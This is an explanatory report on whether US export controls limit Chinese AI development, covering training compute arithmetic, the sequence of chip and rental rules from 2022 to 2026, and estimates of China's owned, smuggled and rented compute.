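# Does a shortage of computing power limit Chinese AI? The evidence from export controls and chip smuggling

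## The claim, the export rules and what would count as evidence

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). These export controls now also cover the memory inside the chips, the machines that make chips and, since November 2026, the rental of chips in data centres abroad. The reasoning is that AI needs a great deal of computing power, or compute, and China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own, so fewer foreign chips should mean weaker Chinese models. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance have kept releasing strong models under the controls, and people disagree sharply about whether a shortage of chips is holding them back.

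The theory rests on scaling laws, which officials in Washington had been following: the observation that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them. If the scaling laws held, a country without the best chips would struggle to build the best models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a guest essay by the historian Chris Miller, describes how this observation led officials to turn a broad effort to keep China technologically behind into one aimed explicitly at AI.

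### What the chips do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Making and using the model both consist mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers an enormous number of times. Most of the multiplications can be done at the same time, so an AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few dozen fast, versatile cores. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

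A chip's performance depends on memory as well as arithmetic speed, because the chip sits idle while it waits for the model's parameters to arrive from memory. Every leading AI chip therefore comes with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked in layers beside the processor. Large models also need many chips at once, so the speed of the links between chips, called the interconnect, matters too. To add up different kinds of chip, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. This unit ignores memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e despite having much more memory.

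Developers use compute for three things. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experiment compute goes into research trials, which include small test models, comparisons of training data and many ideas that fail. Inference compute goes into running the finished model for users. These uses overlap somewhat, because many developers now train a model partly by having it generate huge numbers of attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, and generating those attempts resembles inference. The distinction still matters because a shortage can be mild for one use and severe for another.

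### One training run in chip-days

A worked example shows why. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. A model that uses 40 billion parameters on each token and learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

No chip runs at its peak speed for weeks on end. If an H100 delivers 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 4 × 10²⁴ operations would take one chip 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 116,000 days. Ten thousand chips would finish in about 12 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the work would cost roughly $5.6 million.

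So a company with ten thousand good chips can easily do one final run of this size, and in principle could do thirty a year. A capable Chinese model with a small final run is therefore weak evidence against a chip shortage. If there is a shortage, its effects should show up elsewhere.

A shortage of computing power could slow or reduce a developer's experiments. Suppose the developer first makes 300 trial runs, each using 2 percent of the final run's compute. Together they use six times the compute of the final run and take about 69 days on the same ten thousand chips. A company with a tenth of the chips would need almost two years, so it would more likely try far fewer ideas.

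A shortage could also show up when a developer wants a much larger run. A hundred times the computation would take 11.6 million chip-days, or more than three years on ten thousand chips and about four months on a hundred thousand. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could require millions by 2030.

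Serving users also takes computing power. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 40-billion-parameter model above needs 8 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token it reads or writes. A popular service that handles ten trillion tokens a day would use as much computing every five days as the whole final training run. That would occupy about 23,000 chips around the clock at the same 40 percent efficiency, and probably more in practice, because chips serving users are often idle while they wait for data from memory. These volumes are assumptions chosen to show proportions, and real companies differ widely. Because the final run can be a small share of a company's total computing, it is a poor place to look for a shortage.

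### A binding constraint, and the four links of the claim

Economists call a constraint binding when loosening it slightly would improve the result. Compute is a binding constraint on a Chinese developer if a few more chips would give it better models or let it serve more people. A company with few chips may not be constrained by compute if half of them are idle, while a company with a million chips may badly need another hundred thousand. American developers complain of compute shortages too, so finding that compute is a binding constraint in China would not, on its own, show that the export controls have put China at a disadvantage.

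How many inputs can limit output at once depends on whether one can substitute for another. Suppose output is the smaller of compute, C, and skilled researchers, T, measured in suitable units, so that Q = min(C, T). Then only the scarcer input matters, and a company short of researchers gains nothing from extra chips. If the inputs can partly replace each other, as in Q = C^0.3 × T^0.7 (the exponents are invented), more of either always helps, and doubling compute alone raises output by about 23 percent. Real AI development is surely closer to the second case, since better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. The question is then how much extra chips would help, and how soon something else would offset the gain.

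The claim that a compute shortage caused by American policy holds back Chinese AI has four links:

1. Chinese developers have much less compute than their leading American rivals.
2. Export controls are a main cause of the difference.
3. With more chips, Chinese developers would produce better models.
4. No other limit, such as money, electricity, talent or software, would bite first.

All four have to hold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

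Establishing whether Chinese developers have less compute means counting the chips they can use, which is difficult. A fair total includes legal purchases, domestic chips, diverted chips (those redirected from a declared lawful buyer to a forbidden destination) and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres and use over the network. CSIS argues that national totals mislead, because China needs only to gather enough chips in one place for at least one developer to match the Americans. That is right for the largest training runs but less convincing for inference, where a country's whole stock of chips limits how many people and businesses can use its models.

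Showing that the controls caused a shortfall requires estimating how much computing power China would have had without them. Chinese companies would presumably have bought more Nvidia chips, but they might still have bought fewer than American companies because they had less money to spend or expected less revenue. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, relay reports that the Chinese government has approved foreign chips selectively, in some cases on condition that the buyer also takes domestic ones. Any shortfall that remains after Washington has allowed sales is therefore partly the result of Beijing's decisions. Limits on chipmaking machines may also have reduced China's own chip production, a loss that a count of blocked Nvidia sales would not include.

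What developers say about chip shortages is useful evidence, particularly when they specify which projects they dropped or delayed. But nearly every AI company wants more chips, and a company may claim a shortage to excuse a late product or press a government for subsidies. How developers respond to a change in supply would be better evidence. If a developer receives a large batch of chips and soon trains bigger models, lifts its usage limits or cuts its prices, then a lack of chips was probably holding it back. A developer that leaves the batch in a warehouse was not being held back by a lack of chips.

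Idle chips also bear on the last link, but their existence alone does not disprove the claim. Chips can sit unused with other owners, or across many small, badly run data centres, while the best developers have too few. Idle chips at the leading developers would count against the claim, as would evidence that these developers cannot get the money, engineers or electricity to use the chips they could buy.

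The chain can also hold for one use of compute and fail for another. Miller, for example, concluded in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models but may have made it harder to offer them to users on a large scale.

### Slowing and preventing

Much of the disagreement over the controls comes from people judging them against different aims. One aim is to prevent Chinese developers from reaching some level of capability, and a far more modest one is to delay them. If a Chinese developer releases a strong model, the controls have failed to prevent it, but they may still have delayed it by, say, a year.

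Official statements lean towards delay as the aim, though they are not entirely consistent. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the export rules, gave a narrower purpose. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or develop AI for uses contrary to American security interests, and gave weapons design, military planning and surveillance as the main examples. The Bureau was plainer in December 2024. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) names two primary objectives, "slowing"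 China's development of advanced AI with military potential and impairing the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

Writing for CSIS, Harithas similarly says that the controls are meant to make competing harder until improvised supplies of chips no longer suffice, not to impose a perfect embargo. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and buy time for the United States, but predicts that controls alone will largely fail to do even that, partly because enforcement is leaky. Tang and Tran, who examined the January 2026 rule changes, think the US government has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow it, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

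Simple arithmetic suggests why a chip shortage is more likely to cause delay. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls over time as algorithms improve. Suppose it falls by a factor of three each year, and a Chinese developer has one ninth of its rival's compute. The developer will reach the rival's present level in two years, when that level requires one ninth of the compute it does now. In general, if the required compute falls by a factor of g each year and one developer has 1/k of its rival's compute, the delay is log k ÷ log g years. The formula assumes that both sides learn of better algorithms at the same time and that each puts all its compute into a single run. Neither assumption is quite true, and the delay would shrink if the weaker side had a shortcut and grow if the stronger side kept its best methods secret.

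However, it is hard to test the claim that the controls delay Chinese AI. A supporter of the controls can respond to any Chinese success by saying that it would have come sooner without them, and a claim that no possible result could count against tells us very little. The claim is only worth arguing about if it includes an estimate of how long the delay is. The capability lag, the time between the best American models reaching some level of performance and the best Chinese ones doing so, can be measured in months. But it still has to be compared with what the lag would have been without the controls, and most of the uncertainty is in that comparison.

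### The export rules

Under American export law, a company needs a government licence before it may ship a controlled item. For the most sensitive items, the Bureau reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them. The Bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face special restrictions. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, but the United States asserts jurisdiction over certain foreign goods if their makers relied on American technology, software or tools, as the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

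| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| From 2018 | Pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from China's leading chipmaker, SMIC |
| 7 October 2022 | Forbade unlicensed sales to China of chips above set limits for both speed and interconnect, and of tools and expert help for its advanced chip factories |
| 17 October 2023 | Dropped the interconnect test, added a limit on speed for a given chip area, and extended the ban to foreign branches of Chinese companies |
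| 2 December 2024 | Forbade unlicensed sales of HBM, and restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits |
| July 2025 | Agreed to grant licences for the H20 |
| December 2025 to 13 January 2026 | Opened sales of the more powerful H200, subject to case-by-case approval, a volume cap and a 25 percent tariff |
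| 16 November 2026 | Required a licence to supply or use advanced chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

The first row of the table refers to diplomacy, not a published American rule. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government blocked the sale to SMIC. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers.

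The later export rules build on the one from October 2022. It measured a chip's speed by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the rule only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so a chip with very fast arithmetic and slower links remained legal. For factories, the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set thresholds by type of product, including processors with advanced transistor designs at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, and working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned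 factories making such chips faced a presumption of denial, while the Bureau would judge those for factories owned by foreign multinationals in China case by case.

The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) closed the gap that the interconnect condition had left. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old speed limit or a new limit on performance density, which is speed divided by the area of the chip. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, legal chips into the equivalent of a forbidden one. Sellers of chips just under the limits had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The restrictions also depended on who owned the buyer, so a subsidiary in Singapore with a parent company in Beijing now counted as Chinese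 when it bought chips.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment and three types of software for developing or producing chips. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. HBM matters both for training AI models and for serving users, and a factory that can make processors cannot turn them into competitive AI chips without it.

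In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau published a far more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for buying chips and put controls on the parameters of some AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The rule never took practical effect, so it can't explain later developments in Chinese AI.

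The government told Nvidia about both H20 decisions directly instead of publishing regulations. In April 2025 it informed the company that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. In July it assured Nvidia that it would issue licences, but the requirement remained in force. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* counts this relicensing, together with an agreement that gave the government a share of Nvidia's revenue, as part of a significant loosening of the controls.

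President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the Bureau turned this into a rule on 13 January 2026. According to Tang and Tran, an exporter must certify that its sales will not materially delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to comparable users in the United States. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which allows the government to collect its tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

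Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia or Japan that could not legally be shipped to China. The Bureau had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Overseas rental before the new rule was therefore legally quite different from smuggling, though Morrison Foerster points out that the rule contains contestable assertions about the status of some earlier arrangements.

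The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ends the general permission. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million, on the same scale as the 2022 limit of 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to complete the training run in the example above in five months. Linked data centres count as one. The Bureau will review applications case by case, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos to consumers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for diversion. American companies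 there are exempt. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Reading the dates

Changes in the export rules are the closest thing to an experiment on this question, but their effects may appear long after the rules change. The controls limit new sales but do not take away chips that a company already owns, so a buyer with a large stockpile can keep training models for years after a ban.

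Buyers also react to advance notice of new rules. In 2022 the limits on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day they were announced, and those on chips two weeks later. Some companies complained that this was too fast. The Bureau replied in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on equipment and components. The 2023 chip rule nevertheless came with a month's notice, taking effect on 17 November, and exporters of HBM had until 31 December 2024 to comply. The rental rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau filed it. However, data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence, so Chinese models released in 2026 cannot be used to judge the rule's effect.

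The effects of short-lived rules are hard to judge for a different reason. The H20 requirement lasted about three months before the government reversed it, less time than most developers need to plan, train and release a large model. Any effect would appear much earlier in chip orders and in the capacity to serve users than in a comparison of models.

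## Counting the chips: purchases, stockpiles and rented data centres

By early 2026 China probably had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million in data centres abroad. American companies had several times as much. These figures are all estimates, and the one for rented chips is little better than an informed guess. Researchers who have made such estimates disagree far more about where China's compute comes from than about whether it has much less than the United States.

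### Adding up a national total

The most complete public count is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Zakaria estimated how many chips of each type Chinese companies had obtained through each of four channels, converted the counts to H100e and added them up.

| Channel | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
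|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

An A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100e. An H20 counts as about 15 percent of an H100e, so 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100e.

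The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD are public companies, and their filings give a fair idea of what they sold to China. ChinaTalk takes many of its figures for legal imports from Epoch AI, the research group whose *AI Chip Sales* database combines company earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and press reports. Even with these sources, it is hard to estimate how many A100s went to China, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, whereas it designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China. Chinese chipmakers also disclose some of their shipments.

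Rented chips leave no such trail. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. He therefore listed the clusters that journalists and tender documents had revealed, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier to account for clusters nobody had found. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, and got a median of a little over a million H100e. The biggest single unknown was a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The simulation calculates what the assumptions imply, but it can't verify the multiplier.

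The range for the total may be too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction unless their errors are linked.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, tried to check the total by estimating how many chips Chinese AI services need. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running around the clock, or about 431,000 if chips that serve users are busy 55 percent of the time. He added 128,000 for training, assuming training clusters run for about four months a year. He then divided the sum by 20 percent, his central guess for the share of all China's chips in use at any moment, and got 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

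This agreement is less impressive than it looks. A guess of 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 percent would have given 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to allow for idle time twice, since his figures of 431,000 and 128,000 already include chips that stand idle for part of the time. The chips actually running come to about 271,000 on average, and dividing those by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. His 20 percent refers to chips that China has purchased, so the fair comparison is with the 1.8 million that remain when one removes rentals from Zakaria's total. The two methods then agree only roughly, which is probably all one should expect. (If four fifths of China's chips really were idle at any moment, it would also be harder to believe in a shortage, but the 20 percent comes from conversations and common opinion, not from measurements.)

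A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, gives an official figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the country's AI compute at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an H100 can perform about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers. China therefore had about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or about half that if it refers to 8-bit operations.

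### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e totals are based on peak arithmetic speed, so equal totals of different chips are not equally useful for many purposes. The clearest case is the H20, which Nvidia designed with reduced arithmetic speed but very fast memory. It counts as less than a sixth of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at serving users.

Prices support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e. That is roughly $80,000 per H100e, while the smuggling cases in the same report imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100. Chinese buyers were evidently paying for more than arithmetic, most likely for memory, though a lack of legal alternatives may also have made them willing to pay more.

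H100e figures overstate how well other chips perform in practice. The H800 counts as a full H100, but Nvidia slowed the links between H800s, which is a drawback when thousands of them work on one training run. Chinese-made chips make up half of the total inside China, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. A company with 10,000 H100e of Chinese chips may therefore get considerably less done than one with 10,000 H100s, and the total does not show the difference.

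In November 2026 Epoch AI tried to improve on the unit by introducing an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100e therefore understates the newest chips' advantage over older ones in running agents.

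### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI also publishes a count based on customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e would be 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million, but that figure includes rented chips, while the customs count assigns each chip to the country where it ends up. An Nvidia chip in Johor or Texas therefore counts as Malaysian or American even if a Chinese company uses it. Without the rented million, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent.

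Epoch AI's work on smuggling leads to a similar total. It estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which puts the total at roughly two million H100e. Compared with ChinaTalk, Epoch AI estimates that China smuggled more compute and acquired less by other means, and these differences nearly cancel out. Some of this agreement is expected, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's sales data.

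King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the compute that China will own in 2026 at less than 5 percent of what the United States will own, whereas the customs shares of 10 and 72 percent imply about 14 percent. Part of the difference is surely that American companies own many chips outside the United States. China looks much closer to the United States in data centre power capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Earlier published estimates for China had differed by a factor of 15. These figures cover data centres in general, including many that have no AI chips, so they are a better measure of China's ability to build and power data centres than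 of its AI compute.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

A very large training run needs many chips working together in one place, and a national total does not show how many a developer can combine this way. Satellite images give some idea of that number. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity in August 2026 at 81,000 H100e, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of about $6.4 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times as much compute.

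To get these numbers, Epoch AI follows the construction of each building in successive images. It judges that a building is operating when the structure is complete and the images show coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which suggest the fans are turning. It estimates how much power the building can use from the cooling equipment, then converts power into compute with the help of company statements and information on chip supply and efficiency. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e, and two more brought the site to 81,000 fourteen months later. Epoch AI expects 141,000 in early 2028.

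The difference would matter a great deal for the biggest runs. The hypothetical run of 11.6 million chip-days described earlier would take Horinger 143 days and Colossus 2 about ten days if both used their chips equally well, though Huawei's chips would probably do worse.

However, one site is a small sample, and outsiders know much less about Chinese data centres than about American ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large clusters and treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little. A larger Chinese cluster may be missing from the data, but it would have to be far larger to match Colossus 2, and a site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites.

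### Stockpiles from before the bans

ChinaTalk's estimate of legal imports consists almost entirely of chips that the United States later restricted.

| Chip | When Chinese companies bought it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
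| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

Rumours of the first ban gave Chinese companies time to stock up on chips, according to *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

DeepSeek's V3, the model that brought the company wide attention, shows how long a stockpile can delay the effect of a ban. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, fourteen months after Washington restricted the H800, and reported that training had taken 2.788 million H800 hours. The 116,000 H800s in China could together have done that work in a day. Corvino suspects Chinese companies of understating their compute and raises the figure by half, which would make it a day and a half. DeepSeek had presumably bought the chips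 while it was legal to do so, so V3 is little evidence of what the company could have done without them, though some commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

However, a stockpile quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a country that holds 10 percent of it and buys nothing more will hold 4 percent after a year, 1.6 percent after two and about 0.6 percent after three.

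The older Nvidia chips in China have already become a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies had bought A100s, A800s and H800s totalling about 217,000 H100e by October 2023. The world had something like three million H100e at that time, working back from 20 million at the end of 2025, so these chips were about 7 percent of the total. Two years later they were about 1 percent. Some have since worn out, and ChinaTalk does not subtract those.

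The owner of a stockpile loses much less in absolute terms. Its chips can repeat last year's training run and get better results as algorithms improve, so it will keep releasing better models for some time, but it will find it increasingly hard to match rivals who keep buying. China has never had to rely on a stockpile alone. The H800 replaced the A100, the H20 replaced the H800, and Huawei was producing more chips throughout. Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) in Singapore's *Straits Times*. Those chips alone would have increased the stock inside China by a third.

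### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies increasingly made up for the chips they could not import by renting them abroad. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips, and a Chinese developer reserves several thousand of them and sends its code and training data over the network. The training takes place entirely in Malaysia, and the developer copies the finished model back to China without bringing any chips into the country.

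Until the November 2026 rule, that was generally lawful. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu wrote in an article carried by China Money Network. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a Chinese company could even rent chips inside the United States. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, an Nvidia spokesperson said the rules allowed such data centres "by design". The company argued that shutting them out would hand the Asian market to foreign competitors.

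There were limits on renting chips abroad, which the Chinese business magazine Caijing set out in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the growing risks of using South-East Asian compute. A company on a US sanctions list or the Entity List could not rent controlled chips without a licence. It was also an offence to use a shell company to deceive the data centre about the real customer, or to move the chips to China afterwards.

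Data centre staff told Caijing that many Chinese developers had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home. This suits the chips they have, because training benefits most from Nvidia's newest products, while H20s and Chinese chips can handle much of the work of serving users.

Most of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, especially in Johor, near Singapore. Data centre operators there had contracts for less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 and more than 2.3 gigawatts by 2026, according to research that Caijing cites. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in the region. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that offshore training has risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. Chinese customers have also sought capacity outside the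 region. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider, the Carnegie Endowment reports. A B200 equals about 2.5 H100e, so the contract covered about 37,500 H100e, almost half of what Horinger would have eight months later.

The total amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. King put it between 670,000 and about nine million H100e. The lower bound is based on press reports of actual deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, chips sold to China, and chips set aside for the leading American developers. The remainder is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented.

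Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told the *Straits Times* that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. If there are 1.8 million H100e inside China, that share implies about 770,000 outside it, which lies between King's lower bound and ChinaTalk's million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected before the November rule that rented compute would reach the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. (The second number happens to be the same as ChinaTalk's total for early 2026, but it covers rented chips only.)

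Rented compute was projected to grow 2.8-fold in a year, slightly faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in worldwide chip sales. Renting was therefore a way for Chinese companies to hold their relative position as their old Nvidia chips fell behind. The November rule targeted this renting.

Distance does not seem to make the rented chips much less useful for training. ChinaTalk doubts their value because it thinks data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign sites, but the chips in a training run, which have to exchange data with each other constantly, all sit in the same building. It makes little difference if the engineer giving the instructions is 3,000 kilometres away. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader replied under the article. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*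 lists more ordinary drawbacks, such as small allocations, queues and little freedom to adapt the system. Renting is not in itself a sign of weakness, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, but another government can end the arrangement for Chinese developers.

### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

The best-known accusation about overseas compute concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had impressed Silicon Valley, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that it had "likely" used them to train its models. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which American companies may not sell to Chinese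 ones. Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken the export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Caijing reports that China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and openness, and objected to politicising technology.

Kratsios's two claims differ in law. Buying the servers without a licence would have been illegal even through a foreign subsidiary, since the 2023 rule covers the overseas branches of Chinese companies. Using someone else's GB300s in Thailand was normally allowed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security began to map this kind of rental in August, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* still described it as perfectly legal. So the charge depends largely on who owned the servers, and Kratsios's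 post included no documents showing this. His "likely" also leaves open whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on them.

Moonshot's later behaviour makes it more plausible that the company wanted foreign chips. In early November it was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through specialised cloud companies in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It had also arranged to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped the deal in the week of the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot probably looked abroad because it couldn't get enough suitable chips in China. A count of the chips inside China can therefore miss compute that matters to one of the country's best developers.

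### What single companies have

National totals overstate China's position in one respect, because no Chinese developer has all the country's chips to itself. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That averages about 2.8 million H100e each, as much as ChinaTalk finds for all Chinese companies together, including rented chips. Even the much smaller xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 660,000 H100e, equal to more than a third of the stock inside China. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped two million H100e of the AI chips it makes with Google.

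Spending figures allow a more direct comparison between developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Both Chinese companies spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, and a tenfold difference should hurt their experiments most.

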